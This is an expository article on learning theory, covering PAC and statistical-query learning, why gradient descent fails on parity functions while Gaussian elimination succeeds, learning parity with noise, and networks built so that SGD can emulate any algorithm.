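# Function classes that gradient descent fails to learn and other algorithms learn efficiently

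## What it means for an algorithm to learn a class, and for gradient descent to fail

Computational learning theory studies which functions a machine can learn from examples, and how much data and computing time it needs to learn them. Most neural networks learn by gradient descent, which makes many small changes to a network's numerical parameters, each in the direction that most reduces its error. For some kinds of function, gradient descent provably makes no progress, or needs far more data or time than another algorithm that solves the same problem quickly. But a network can also fail for reasons unrelated to gradient descent, and distinguishing these cases requires some definitions.

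### Learning a class from examples

A target function labels each input, a string of n bits, yes or no. The learner is not told the target, but is given training examples and a function class, which is a set of candidate functions that contains the target. Each example is an input drawn at random from some input distribution, together with the target's label for it. The learner uses the examples to produce a hypothesis, its own rule for labelling inputs. The test error of the hypothesis is the probability that it mislabels a fresh input from the same distribution. Guessing by coin flip has test error 1/2.

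In 1984 Leslie Valiant formalized this picture as probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. An algorithm PAC-learns a class if, for every target in the class, every input distribution and every ε and δ between 0 and 1, it outputs a hypothesis with test error at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. The definition allows failure with probability δ because a random sample can be unrepresentative. The algorithm is efficient if its running time and the number of examples it uses grow at most polynomially in n, 1/ε and 1/δ, for example as n² or n³ rather than 2ⁿ.

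A small example is the class of conjunctions, which are ANDs of conditions on single bits, such as "bit 3 is one and bit 7 is zero". A conjunction can require each bit to be one, require it to be zero or ignore it, so there are 3ⁿ conjunctions on n bits, about 3.5 billion for n = 20. The learner starts with all 2n possible conditions. For each example labeled yes, it removes the conditions that the example violates. It never removes a condition of the true rule, because every yes example meets all of those. By a standard counting argument, (n ln 3 + ln(1/δ))/ε examples are enough. For n = 20, 5% error and 99% confidence, that is about 530 examples, which the learner goes through once.

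A weak learner only has to beat chance by a non-negligible margin, with test error below 1/2 − 1/nᶜ for some constant c. Robert Schapire proved in 1990 that a weak learner that works under every input distribution can be turned into a strong one through boosting, which reruns it on reweighted data and combines the results. This equivalence can fail when the distribution is fixed. *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (Reyzin, 2020) gives the example of a target that answers "yes" if the first bit is on or if a parity function is true. A parity function tells whether the number of ones in some hidden subset of the bits is odd or even. On uniformly random inputs, always answering "yes" is right three quarters of the time, but reaching 99% requires finding the hidden subset. Results about gradient descent usually fix the distribution, so it matters whether a claim of failure means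 "stays at chance" or "never reaches small error".

### Gradient descent

A neural network computes a function f_w(x) of the input x, where w is a list of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. A loss function measures how far each output is from the correct label y. One example is the squared loss, (f_w(x) − y)². Training starts from an initialization of w, usually random. Each step then computes the gradient, which is the list of derivatives of the average loss with respect to each parameter, and moves all the parameters a small distance in the opposite direction.

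At each step, gradient descent (GD) averages the gradient of the loss over all the training data, while stochastic gradient descent (SGD) averages it over a small fresh batch, sometimes of size one. Both estimate the population gradient, which is the average over the entire data distribution. Computers also store numbers to a limited number of digits. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) includes this limit in its formal model of training by clipping every entry of the gradient to the range from −1 to 1 and rounding it to a multiple of ρ, the gradient precision. Several of the results about SGD depend on this clipping and rounding.

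### Statistical queries

The population gradient is a list of averages. This simple fact connects neural networks to a model of learning that is older than deep learning. In 1998 Kearns, in *Efficient noise-tolerant learning from statistical queries*, proposed to forbid the learner to look at individual examples at all. A statistical query (SQ) algorithm submits a function φ(x, y) with values between −1 and 1, together with a tolerance τ. It gets back a number v that satisfies

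|v − E[φ(x, y)]| ≤ τ,

where E is the average over the distribution of labelled examples. A query might ask how often the first two bits agree while the label is positive, to take an illustration from *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*. Any v in the permitted range is a valid answer, and the learner must succeed whichever one it gets. In a proof, therefore, an adversary may choose the errors. The adversary's best move is usually a dull one: if the true average is smaller than τ in size, return zero.

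An SQ algorithm is efficient if it makes polynomially many queries, each computable in polynomial time and with a tolerance τ of at least one over a polynomial in n. The lower bound on τ lets a learner answer the queries from polynomially many ordinary examples, because averaging over roughly log(k/δ)/τ² examples per query answers all k queries within tolerance with probability at least 1 − δ.

Conjunctions pass this test. For each of the 2n conditions, the learner asks how often the label is yes and the condition fails. The true answer is exactly zero for every condition in the true rule. It keeps every condition whose reported answer is at most the tolerance τ, and setting τ = ε/(4n) keeps the total error to at most ε. With n = 20 and ε = 0.05, that means 40 queries at a tolerance of 1/1,600. Answering them by plain averaging takes about 11 million examples under Hoeffding's bound, against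 530 for the direct method, but the number is still polynomial in n and 1/ε.

Kearns wanted algorithms that survive wrong labels, and proved that any class an SQ algorithm learns efficiently is also efficiently learnable when a random fraction of the labels is flipped. For gradient descent the interest lies in a restricted version, the correlational SQ (CSQ) algorithm. It may ask only for E[y·g(x)], the correlation of the label with some function g of the input. The gradient of the squared loss has just this form. Expanding the derivative, as Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, does, gives

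∇E[(f_w(x) − y)²] = 2E[f_w(x)∇f_w(x)] − 2E[y∇f_w(x)].

The first term does not contain the label, so anyone who knows the input distribution can compute it without data. All the information a training step gains about the target comes from the second term, which amounts to one correlational query per parameter, where g is the derivative of the network's output with respect to that parameter.

Zhao extends the comparison from one step to a whole training run. Suppose GD on the population gradient takes T steps with p parameters and adds Gaussian noise of scale s to each update. A CSQ algorithm whose tolerance is about δs/(T√p) can then reproduce the run exactly with probability 1 − δ. So if no efficient CSQ algorithm learns a class, noisy GD can learn it only with an enormous number of steps, an enormous network or almost no noise.

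How much does the restriction to correlations cost? If the labels are ±1 and the input distribution is known, nothing. The average of any query q splits into

½E[q(x, 1)y] − ½E[q(x, −1)y] + ½E[q(x, 1)] + ½E[q(x, −1)],

which is two correlational queries and two averages without labels. If the distribution is unknown, CSQ algorithms are strictly weaker. Reyzin cites halfspaces, the functions that tell on which side of a flat boundary an input lies: SQ algorithms learn them under every distribution and CSQ algorithms do not. Real-valued labels open another gap, because a general query can ask for E[y²g(x)], a quantity that never occurs in the gradient of the squared loss.

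The main advantage of these models is that they allow proofs of impossibility without unproved assumptions. The main tool is the SQ dimension of a class under a distribution, the largest number d such that the class contains d functions of which any two have correlation at most 1/d in size. A single query function can correlate noticeably with only a few of these. A short proof by Balázs Szörényi, which Reyzin reproduces, shows that at most 2d/(dτ² − 1) of them can have a correlation with the query as large as the tolerance τ. Zero is a valid answer for all the others, so it eliminates very few candidates, and the learner needs about (dτ² − 1)/2 queries. With a trillion nearly uncorrelated functions and a tolerance of one in a thousand, each query removes about two million candidates, and the search takes about half a million queries.

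A statistical query (SQ) bound applies to training on population gradients that are noisy or computed at coarse precision. Extending it to SGD as used in practice requires a further argument, because a small batch carries information about individual examples, and SGD on a specially built network can simulate any efficient learning algorithm.

### Too little data, too little time, or the wrong algorithm

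The simplest reason for failure is statistical hardness, which means that the data do not contain enough information to determine the answer. Kearns and Valiant's *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* (1994) describes the one-time pad, a cipher in which Alice and Bob share a secret table of random bits and combine each bit of a message with a fresh bit from the table. An eavesdropper, Eve, hears uniformly random bits whatever the message is, so no amount of computing will help her recover it. For function classes, the usual measure of how much data any learner needs is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way.

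Kearns and Valiant prove computational hardness by using a different kind of cipher, public-key encryption. Anyone can encrypt with a public key, so Eve can make her own training data by choosing messages, encrypting them and recording the pairs. Each pair is a labelled example of the decryption function. That function has a small circuit, so the examples contain enough information to learn it, but if Eve could do so efficiently, she could read Bob's mail. Kearns and Valiant showed that Boolean formulae, finite automata and constant-depth threshold circuits (a simplified kind of neural network) can all represent such functions. An efficient algorithm that predicted any of these classes even slightly better than guessing would break the RSA cryptosystem.

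In 2009 Klivans and Sherstov, in *Cryptographic Hardness for Learning Intersections of Halfspaces*, did the same for a class that looks simple. An intersection of halfspaces outputs yes when the input lies on the correct side of every one of several flat boundaries. An efficient algorithm for learning intersections of nᵉ halfspaces, for any constant e > 0, would give efficient solutions to problems about short vectors in lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe to be hard. Tiegel (2026), in *Improved Hardness Results for Learning Intersections of Halfspaces*, shows hardness for any number of halfspaces that grows faster than log log n, under a stronger but still standard lattice assumption. Nobody has a polynomial-time algorithm that learns intersections of two halfspaces under every distribution, but there is hardly any evidence that none exists.

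These theorems allow the learner to output any rule that is quick to evaluate. This is called improper learning, whereas proper learning requires the hypothesis to come from the target's own class. The distinction limits what a famous hardness result implies about neural networks. *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* (Blum and Rivest, 1988) shows that it is NP-complete to decide whether any weights make a network of two hidden threshold units and one output unit fit a given set of examples. An efficient method for this problem would therefore also solve thousands of others for which no efficient method is known. But the result is about fitting that particular network, so it does not rule out efficient improper learning. Blum and Rivest also point out that if the output unit instead computes an exclusive-or, any data the network can fit can also be fit by a single threshold unit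 that receives the products of all pairs of inputs as additional inputs. Linear programming finds that unit's weights in polynomial time.

Whether a class can be learned efficiently can also depend on the number of examples. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness*, Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2025) construct a class in which each function corresponds to a logical formula. On inputs that begin with the formula, the function returns one bit of a solution to it, encoded with an error-correcting code. On all other inputs it returns zero. A single useful example reveals the formula, which a learner with unlimited time can then solve by brute force. With on the order of n examples, the learner has seen most of the encoded solution and doesn't need to solve the formula. With only on the order of log n examples, no efficient algorithm succeeds unless P = NP. A network that fails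 on a small data set may therefore be facing a problem that no efficient algorithm could solve with so few examples.

That leaves classes that gradient training fails to learn even though the data suffice and an efficient algorithm exists. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017) describes how this can happen. For certain families of functions, the gradient at any fixed setting of the weights is, with high probability, nearly the same whichever function produced the labels. This holds for every architecture, so making the network deeper or wider doesn't help. Parities are the standard example. Gaussian elimination efficiently recovers the hidden subset of input bits, but no efficient statistical query (SQ) algorithm does.

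A separation is a proof that one kind of algorithm can learn a class within stated resources and another kind cannot. Proving only that GD fails on a class does not establish a separation, because the class may be computationally hard for every algorithm.

### A network that exists and a network that training finds

Defenders of neural networks sometimes point out that a large enough network can represent any function. This is true and does not help much. Liang and Lin (2022), in *Lower Bounds in Statistical Query model*, write out a two-layer network that computes the parity of k chosen bits exactly. Let z be the number of ones among those bits, and let σ(t) be the larger of t and 0, the common ReLU unit. The combination

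2σ(z − s + ½) − 4σ(z − s) + 2σ(z − s − ½)

equals 1 when z = s and 0 at every other whole number. Add up one such bump for each s from 0 to k, with alternating signs, and the result is the parity, from 3(k + 1) hidden units. Anyone who knows which k bits matter can write down the weights in a minute. The trouble lies in finding out which bits those are.

In general, a network's capacity is a poor guide to what training will achieve. Networks of polynomial size can represent every function that a computer evaluates in polynomial time, including decryption functions. Abbe and colleagues observe that if training always found the best weights, it would learn all of these functions, and public-key cryptography would be impossible. They also note that when a network has many more parameters than there are examples, many weight settings fit the training data perfectly, but most of them predict badly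 on fresh inputs. GD tends to find particular ones among them, and may do better than a method that picks any perfect fit.

### What a separation has to fix

At least eight things must be specified before anyone could prove or refute the statement "gradient descent cannot learn X".

- Class or single function. If the target is one known function, an algorithm can simply output it. Failure on a single function makes sense only for a given network and a given way of starting it.
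- Input distribution. *The informativeness of the gradient revisited* (2025) extends the result about uninformative gradients to any class whose functions are almost pairwise independent, with any regular architecture and loss, unless someone has carefully tuned the input distribution. The exception is a live one. Attacks on learning with errors, a cryptographic problem about noisy linear equations, have obtained better gradients from specially chosen inputs, and a learner can often compute such examples from ordinary ones.
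- Architecture. Some bounds hold for every network of polynomial size, others only for a particular design.
- Initialization. Starting weights can contain a program. According to *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020), SGD with small batches learns parities in polynomial time from a careful initialization that does not depend on which parity is the target.
- Loss. The reduction to correlational queries relies on the squared loss, in whose gradient the label appears only as a multiplier.
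- Batch size. Large batches push SGD towards the population gradient, and so towards the reach of SQ bounds.
- Precision. What counts is ρ relative to the batch size, since fine digits can carry information about individual examples.
- Noise. Noise in the gradient weakens GD, while noise in the labels can ruin the competitor. Gaussian elimination breaks down once a constant fraction of the labels is wrong, and the separation for parities then loses its efficient algorithm.

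A theorem that covers all architectures and initializations is far stronger than one about a standard network with random initial weights, though the weaker theorem may cover a setting closer to what practitioners use.

### Polynomial and superpolynomial gaps

Separations also differ in size. A gap is polynomial if the slower method needs, for instance, n³ examples where the faster one needs n. It is superpolynomial if the resources the slower method needs eventually outgrow every fixed power of n. At n = 100, n³ is a million, while the superpolynomial functions n^(log₂ n) and 2ⁿ are about 2 × 10¹³ and 10³⁰. Both methods are efficient in the PAC sense if the gap is polynomial, but only the faster one is if the gap is superpolynomial.

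Tiegel proves that an SQ algorithm for learning intersections of k halfspaces in n dimensions needs either exponentially many queries or a tolerance as small as n^(−Ω(k)), where Ω(k) means at least some constant times k. By the usual conversion, a tolerance of τ corresponds to about 1/τ² examples, so the bound suggests that the number of examples needed is n to a power proportional to k. This number is polynomial in n for three halfspaces, but superpolynomial if k grows with n, however slowly.

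Superpolynomial gaps make for cleaner theorems, since no constant factor or faster computer will close them as n grows. At practical sizes, though, a polynomial gap can matter more. For inputs with a million coordinates, going from n to n² examples means going from a million to a trillion, while an algorithm that takes 2ⁿ steps on n-bit inputs finishes in well under a second on a laptop when n is 20.

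## Parity of an unknown set of bits: Gaussian elimination succeeds and gradients carry almost no signal

The input is n bits, each independently 0 or 1 with equal probability. Each parity function has a subset of the bit positions, and outputs 1 if the bits in that subset contain an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. Different subsets give different functions, so the class has 2ⁿ members, including the constant function 0 for the empty subset. The learner is given the class and the input distribution, but not the subset that produced the labels.

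### Recovering the subset by elimination

Describe the hidden subset by n unknown bits v₁, …, vₙ, where vᵢ is 1 if position i belongs to it. The label of an input x is then v₁x₁ + … + vₙxₙ modulo 2, which means that only the remainder after division by 2 counts and 1 + 1 = 0. So each labelled example is a linear equation in the unknowns. Suppose that n = 4 and that the hidden subset consists of positions 1, 3 and 4. Five random examples might be these:

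| Input | Label | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| 1101 | 0 | v₁ + v₂ + v₄ = 0 |
| 0110 | 1 | v₂ + v₃ = 1 |
| 1011 | 1 | v₁ + v₃ + v₄ = 1 |
| 0111 | 0 | v₂ + v₃ + v₄ = 0 |
| 1110 | 0 | v₁ + v₂ + v₃ = 0 |

Modulo 2, anything added to itself is 0, so adding two equations cancels the unknowns they share. Adding the equations for 0110 and 0111 leaves v₄ = 1, and adding those for 0110 and 1110 leaves v₁ = 1. Substituting both values into the top equation gives v₂ = 0, and the equation for 0110 then gives v₃ = 1. The equation for 1011 is the sum of the two equations above it, so the learner could have predicted its label and learned nothing new from it.

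Because random examples are sometimes redundant in this way, n of them may not be enough. A wrong subset predicts the label of a random example correctly half the time, so it fits all of m examples with probability 2⁻ᵐ. There are 2ⁿ − 1 wrong subsets, so the chance that any of them fits all m examples is below 2ⁿ⁻ᵐ. With n + 10 examples, this chance is below one in a thousand, whatever n is. With exactly n examples, the solution is unique about 29% of the time, and a learner that draws examples one by one needs about n + 1.6 on average. No method could use many fewer, since specifying the subset takes n bits and each label supplies at most one. The computation takes on the order of n³ single-bit operations, or about 27,000 for n = 30.

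### Why the gradient barely depends on the target

The gradient analysis is easier with labels written as +1 for even and −1 for odd. The product of two different parities is then the parity of the positions that belong to exactly one of the two subsets, because positions in both cancel. This product is +1 on half of all inputs and −1 on the other half, so its average is zero. Any two different parities are therefore uncorrelated and agree on exactly half of the inputs.

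This is true even if the subsets differ in a single position. In the example above, a learner that chose positions 1 and 3 and missed only position 4 would be right half the time, which is no better than chance. An almost correct subset is no more accurate than any other wrong subset, so a method that improves its guess by small steps gets no signal that it is close.

Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Ohad Shamir and Shaked Shammah turned this into a bound on gradients in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*. Take half the squared loss, to avoid a factor of 2, and fix the network's weights. Let g_j(x) be the derivative of the network's output f_w(x) with respect to weight number j. The target h enters entry j of the population gradient only through the correlation E[h(x)g_j(x)]. Now compute this correlation for each of the 2ⁿ parities in turn. Since the parities are uncorrelated and each has an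 average square of 1, they behave like perpendicular axes of length 1, and Pythagoras's theorem applies to them:

Σ_h (E[h(x)g_j(x)])² = E[g_j(x)²].

The right-hand side is a fixed number, which the 2ⁿ parities have to divide among themselves. Averaged over the targets, the squared correlation is therefore E[g_j(x)²]/2ⁿ. Adding up all the weights gives the result: the part of the gradient that depends on the target has, on average over targets, a squared length of at most

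G²/2ⁿ,

where G, the gradient scale, is an upper bound on the root-mean-square length of the vector of derivatives (g₁, g₂, …).

Adding layers or units changes the functions g_j and perhaps G, but not the division by 2ⁿ. The bound also holds for the hinge and logistic losses, which practitioners prefer for binary labels. With labels of ±1, the derivative of such a loss splits into a term that doesn't depend on the label and a term proportional to it, and the rest of the derivation is unchanged.

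The bound is on an average over targets, so the signal can still be strong for a few of them. For example, if g_j is itself a parity, it correlates perfectly with that parity and not at all with any other. But by Chebyshev's inequality, at n = 30 the target-dependent part of the gradient is longer than G/1000 for fewer than one parity in a thousand.

At n = 30 there are about 1.07 billion parities, and the target-dependent part of the gradient typically has length G/32,768. An average over m random examples has a sampling error of roughly G/√m. The target-dependent part is as large as this error only when m is about 2³⁰, or a billion examples, whereas Gaussian elimination needs 32 examples on average. There are only 2³⁰ different inputs, so a learner with a billion examples could store most of the labels in a table.

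The billion is an estimate for measuring one gradient at one setting of the weights, not a proven requirement for training. The gradient on a single example is (f_w(x) − y)∇f_w(x), and unless ∇f_w(x) is zero, anyone who knows x and the weights can compute the label y from it. A list of single-example gradients can therefore contain everything Gaussian elimination needs, and training loses this information only when it averages them. For this reason, as *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* points out, a nearly constant population gradient does not by itself prove that SGD fails, and SGD on a specially built network does learn parities.

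### Kearns's theorem

Long before the gradient bound, Kearns proved the more general result that no SQ algorithm learns parities efficiently, even when the inputs are uniform and the target is random. In his model, the algorithm queries the probability of an event. He shows that, for any event, the true probability has a variance of at most 1/2ⁿ⁺² across parities.

So the oracle can reply to each query with the average answer over all parities. This reply differs from the correct answer by more than the tolerance τ for at most a fraction 1/(2ⁿ⁺²τ²) of parities. With n = 100 and a tolerance of one in a million, even a billion queries rule out fewer than one parity in a billion. For all the others, the learner receives identical replies and outputs the same hypothesis. If that hypothesis is close to one parity, it is wrong on about half of the inputs for every other parity, so the learner fails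 for almost every target.

The class has VC dimension n, so a number of examples linear in n is enough to learn it, but an SQ algorithm has no way to combine examples. Suppose it could query the probability that n random labeled examples determine a unique subset and that this subset contains position i. This probability is about 0.29 if position i belongs to the hidden subset and zero if it does not, so n such queries, one for each position, with a tolerance of 0.1 would reveal the whole subset. But queries about only a few examples at a time do not help. Avrim Blum, Adam Kalai and Hal Wasserman prove in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* that if queries about groups of O(log n) examples are enough to beat chance on some class, then queries about single examples are enough too.

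Kearns's oracle may choose its errors to mislead the learner, whereas a real computer's errors are not chosen that way. Boix-Adserà's *Average-case statistical query algorithms* shows that random noise is almost as damaging. If the learner makes q queries and each answer carries Gaussian noise of scale s, then an additional adversarial error much smaller than s/q barely changes the distribution of the answers. Lower bounds for adversarial errors that small therefore also apply to Gaussian noise.

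### A bound for noisy gradient descent

Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon worked out what this kind of argument implies for the accuracy of a trained network. Their central quantity, which Abbe and Sandon (2018), in *Provable limitations of deep learning*, call cross-predictability, measures how well one random member of a class predicts another. Draw two functions F and F′ independently from the class, compute their correlation over random inputs, square it, and average over the draws:

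C = E_{F,F′}[(E_x[F(x)F′(x)])²].

Two parities have correlation 1 if they use the same subset of bits and 0 otherwise, so C is the probability of drawing the same subset twice, which is 2⁻ⁿ.

The version of the theorem in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* adds the batch size. Each training step computes a gradient on m fresh examples and adds Gaussian noise of scale σ to every weight. Then

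accuracy ≤ ½ + (J/σ)(1/m + C)^(1/4),

where accuracy is an average over the random target. J, the "junk flow", is the sum over all steps of the learning rate times the length of the average gradient when the labels are coin flips. If training clips every gradient entry to the range from −A to A, then J is at most γTA√p for learning rate γ, T steps and p weights.

The proof compares training on the real labels with training on coin-flip labels, which ends at accuracy ½. The two runs receive slightly different gradients at each step. If the difference is small compared with the noise level σ, the noise masks it, and the two distributions of weights stay nearly the same. The total discrepancy between the distributions is at most the sum of these differences, and C controls their size.

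For parities the exponent improves from ¼ to ½, so we can put in realistic numbers. If n = 100 and a network with a million weights is trained on the exact population gradient for 100,000 steps, with learning rate 0.01 and gradients clipped at 1, then J is at most a million. Noise of scale 10⁻⁷ on each weight is enough to keep the accuracy within about one percentage point of chance. This noise is comparable in size to the rounding error of 32-bit arithmetic for weights near 1, though rounding errors are not independent Gaussian noise.

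The 1/m term makes the bound too weak to rule out learning in ordinary training. With batches of 1,000 examples, the fourth root of 1/m is about 0.18. Multiplied by any realistic J/σ, it exceeds ½, and the bound then allows any accuracy up to 100%. The theorem therefore covers GD with full gradients or very large batches and leaves the case of SGD with small batches open. *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (2026) makes a related objection to the whole SQ explanation. The noise in real SGD is the difference between the batch gradient and the population gradient, so it depends on the data, whereas the SQ model treats it as an arbitrary error.

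The other conditions are needed too. Without a limit on the number of weights, a network could contain a ready-made section for each of the 2ⁿ parities. Without noise, a designer could balance parts of the network so finely that later training steps amplify the tiny differences between early gradients. But the conditions are mild. For large n, the theorem for parities shows that no polynomial-size network trained this way can exceed an accuracy of ½ + 2^(−n/10), even with up to 2^(n/10) steps and a noise variance as small as 2^(−n/10). Adding that little noise to the labels instead would not stop elimination, because rounding each label to the nearest valid value would remove it, so the failure comes from gradient descent and not from bad data.

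Cross-predictability describes a typical member of a class, while the SQ dimension describes the hardest collection of members. For example, a class could contain the 2ⁿ parities and roughly 2^(n²) functions that copy the first input bit except on n inputs. Its SQ dimension is at least 2ⁿ, but a random draw almost certainly gives one of the easy functions, so the cross-predictability C is close to 1.

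Cross-predictability also applies to problems that do not look like parities. In one of Abbe and Sandon's examples, a learner is given an addition problem in an unfamiliar script and one digit of a proposed sum, and must decide whether that digit is correct without knowing which symbol stands for which digit. If the inputs make both answers equally common, the class has low cross-predictability and noisy GD fails. But each example that shows a correct last digit gives a linear equation in the values of the symbols, and solving enough of these equations identifies the digit each symbol stands for.

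### What happens in training

"Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning" (2017) also reports an experiment in which a network was trained on the parity of a random subset of the bits for each input length n. The network had one hidden layer of 10n ReLU units and a single linear output unit, and it was trained with the hinge loss. About 3n/2 hidden units are enough to represent any parity, so the network was large enough. Accuracy after a fixed number of training steps fell as n grew. At around n = 30, it stayed at chance for what the paper describes as a reasonable training time.

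A training run of limited length can't show whether a network would never learn or would have learned later. It does rule out the explanation that the network was too small to represent the answer.

With a small training set, gradient descent can fit the training labels and still fail to learn the parity. Abbe and Sandon drew images of 13 × 13 squares, each black with probability ½, and labelled each image by whether the number of black squares was even or odd. They used SGD to train a network with three hidden layers of 128 ReLU units on 1,000 images. The network labelled the training images correctly but did no better than guessing on new ones. Elimination needs several times fewer examples for 169 bits, so the data were enough to identify the rule, but the network memorized them instead. The target was the parity of all the squares, a single fixed function, so the bounds that average over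 unknown subsets do not apply to it directly.

### Wrong labels

All of this assumes correct labels. Now let each label be wrong with probability η, independently of everything else. Elimination works by adding examples, and errors accumulate in the sums. The sum of s labels is correct with probability

½ + ½(1 − 2η)ˢ.

In the four-bit example, v₄ was the sum of two labels. If 10% of labels are wrong, that sum is right 82% of the time, which is still useful. But for n = 100, recovering one unknown typically means adding about 50 examples, and the result is right only 50.0007% of the time.

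If the noise rate η is below about 1/n, a set of n random examples has a decent chance of containing no errors, so the learner can run elimination on many such sets and test each answer on further data. For much higher noise rates, such as 1/√n or a constant, no polynomial-time algorithm is known. Jiang, Wen and Chen (2023) note in *Practically Solving LPN in High Noise Regimes Faster Using Neural Networks* that this is true of quantum algorithms too.

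This is the problem of learning parity with noise (LPN). When η is a constant, on the order of n examples still determine the answer, so the problem is not statistically hard. The true parity disagrees with the fewest labels, and a learner with unlimited time can find it by trying all 2ⁿ parities. Cryptographers have built authentication protocols and public-key encryption on the assumption that no efficient algorithm can find it. If they are right, the failure of gradient descent on noisy parities is not evidence of a weakness specific to gradients.

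### A separation that survives noise

This left open whether any class can be learned efficiently from noisy labels but not by SQ algorithms. Every class that SQ algorithms learn efficiently is also efficiently learnable from noisy labels, but parity, the obvious candidate for a difference, had no efficient noise-tolerant algorithm. In *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*, Blum, Kalai and Wasserman found such a class: parities that depend only on the first k of the n bits, where k is about log n · log log n. The learner knows that the other bits are irrelevant. They only make n larger, which gives a polynomial-time algorithm more time to run.

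The algorithm is a version of elimination that adds far fewer examples. It draws many more examples than it needs and divides the k relevant bits into a blocks of b bits each. Then it proceeds as follows:

1. Sort the examples into groups that have the same last block.
2. In each group, pick one example, add it to all the others and discard it. The last block of every remaining example is now zero.
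3. Do the same with the next-to-last block, and so on until only the first block can contain ones.
4. Look for the input 1000…0. The sum of the labels that went into it is a guess at v₁.
5. Repeat with fresh examples and take a majority vote, then shift the positions to find the other unknowns.

Each round uses up at most 2ᵇ examples and doubles the number of original examples in each sum, so the final sums each contain 2^(a−1) examples. For k = 40, split into four blocks of ten, each final sum contains eight. With 10% of labels wrong, a sum of eight has the correct label 58% of the time, and about 500 votes determine one unknown with 99.9% confidence. Ordinary elimination would add about 20 examples per sum, be correct 50.6% of the time and need about 100,000 votes. The block method uses thousands of examples per vote instead of about 40, but this trade-off becomes more favorable as k grows.

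With the best choice of a and b, the running time and the number of examples are both 2^(O(k/log k)). When k is about log n · log log n, the exponent is on the order of log n, so both are polynomial in n. But the class contains 2ᵏ parities, or about n^(log log n), all pairwise uncorrelated. Because this number is superpolynomial, no efficient SQ algorithm learns the class.

The gap is narrow, as Blum, Kalai and Wasserman acknowledge, because log log n grows very slowly. If k is only a constant times log n, trying every subset already takes polynomial time. If k is much larger than log n · log log n, the new algorithm takes more than polynomial time. For parities on all n bits, it needs 2^(O(n/log n)) time and as many examples, which is only slightly better than trying every subset. It also tolerates less noise than SQ algorithms do. Kearns's definition allows the running time to grow only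 polynomially in 1/(1 − 2η), and the block method's running time grows faster than that as η approaches ½. Still, the separation is proved for any constant noise rate, and it shows that a learner can tolerate wrong labels and still look at individual examples.

### Neural networks on noisy parities

Wrong labels harm an average much less than a long sum. They multiply the label's correlation with any function by 1 − 2η, so measuring that correlation to the same relative precision takes about 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many examples, whatever n is. When n is small and the noise is high, this can make gradient training faster than elimination. Jiang and colleagues trained two-layer networks with Adam, a common variant of SGD, on an unlimited supply of fresh examples. They compared the running times with those of a method that guesses a set of error-free examples and runs elimination on it.

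| Bits | Noise rate | Network, one GPU | Guessing and elimination, 64 cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.40 | 39 seconds | 0.4 seconds |
| 20 | 0.498 | 730 seconds | 6,407 seconds |
| 30 | 0.40 | 139 seconds | 26 seconds |
| 30 | 0.45 | 374 seconds | 682 seconds |
| 30 | 0.49 | 1,576 seconds | no success in 3 hours |

The networks counted as successful once they labelled 80% of clean test inputs correctly. So networks can learn 30-bit parities, even from very noisy labels, although the 2017 experiment found no progress at that length. This is consistent with the lower bounds, which are exponential in n, because 2³⁰ is within reach of a GPU that can process tens of millions of such short inputs per second. Each additional bit doubles the number of candidate parities, and at n = 100 no amount of hardware would be enough.

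The comparison also favors the networks somewhat, because Jiang and colleagues did not test them against the Walsh–Hadamard transform, a classical method that computes the correlation of the labels with all 2ⁿ parities at once. The transform takes about n·2ⁿ additions, which is fewer than two billion for n = 26.

On a larger problem, they combined a network with block elimination. Starting from 12 billion examples of a 125-bit parity with a noise rate of 0.25, block elimination produced 110 million examples in which only 26 bits mattered. The noise rate rose to 0.498, as the formula above gives for sums of eight labels. The program then tried the possible values of six of the unknowns and left the other 20 to the network, which took 66 minutes. After a second pass of this kind and a classical decoding step, the program had the whole subset in about three and a half hours, compared with an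 estimated 4.2 days for an earlier combination of classical methods.

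## Networks built so that stochastic gradient descent can run any learning algorithm

The lower bounds for parities cover gradients averaged over the whole distribution or over very large batches. An equally general lower bound for SGD on single examples would be false, as *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, by Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon, shows. For any polynomial-time learning algorithm, the paper constructs a polynomial-size network and a set of initial weights from which one-example SGD imitates the algorithm. If the algorithm reaches accuracy α on a class, the trained network reaches α minus an amount that vanishes as n grows. Gaussian elimination learns parities in polynomial time, so SGD can learn them too with such a network and initial weights.

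The initial weights do not depend on the target and need not depend on the class. The designer can fix a constant c and build in a meta-algorithm that learns any class learnable from nᶜ examples with nᶜ computing time per example, so the same initial weights work for all of those classes.

### A computer that gradient steps can write to

The construction turns the network into a small computer that uses some of its weights as memory. Training has to change the memory in a controlled way and leave the computing part intact. Both requirements depend on an activation function that outputs 2 for every input above 3/2, −2 for every input below −3/2, and x³ for inputs between −1 and 1. The derivative is zero where the function is flat, so SGD does not change the weights leading into a unit whose input lies there.

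In the computing part, 2 stands for true and −2 for false. A unit that adds two such values and subtracts 2 works as an AND gate, because its input is 2 if both are true and −2 or −6 otherwise. Adding 2 instead gives an OR gate, and a single connection of weight −1 gives a NOT gate. Every gate's input is at least 2 in absolute value, so the gates always operate on the flat parts of the activation function, and training never alters the gates. Polynomially many gates can run any polynomial-time computation, including elimination.

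Each memory weight lies on a path to the output that the computing part of the network can open or block, and SGD changes the weight only when the path is open. In the noise-tolerant version of the construction, a memory weight starts at ¼, and the network outputs ½ throughout the storage phase. The derivative of the squared loss with respect to the output is then −1 if the label is +1, and 3 if the label is −1. With the right learning rate, one step adds ¼ to the weight if the label is +1, giving ½, and subtracts ¾ if the label is −1, giving −½. The sign of the weight then records the label.

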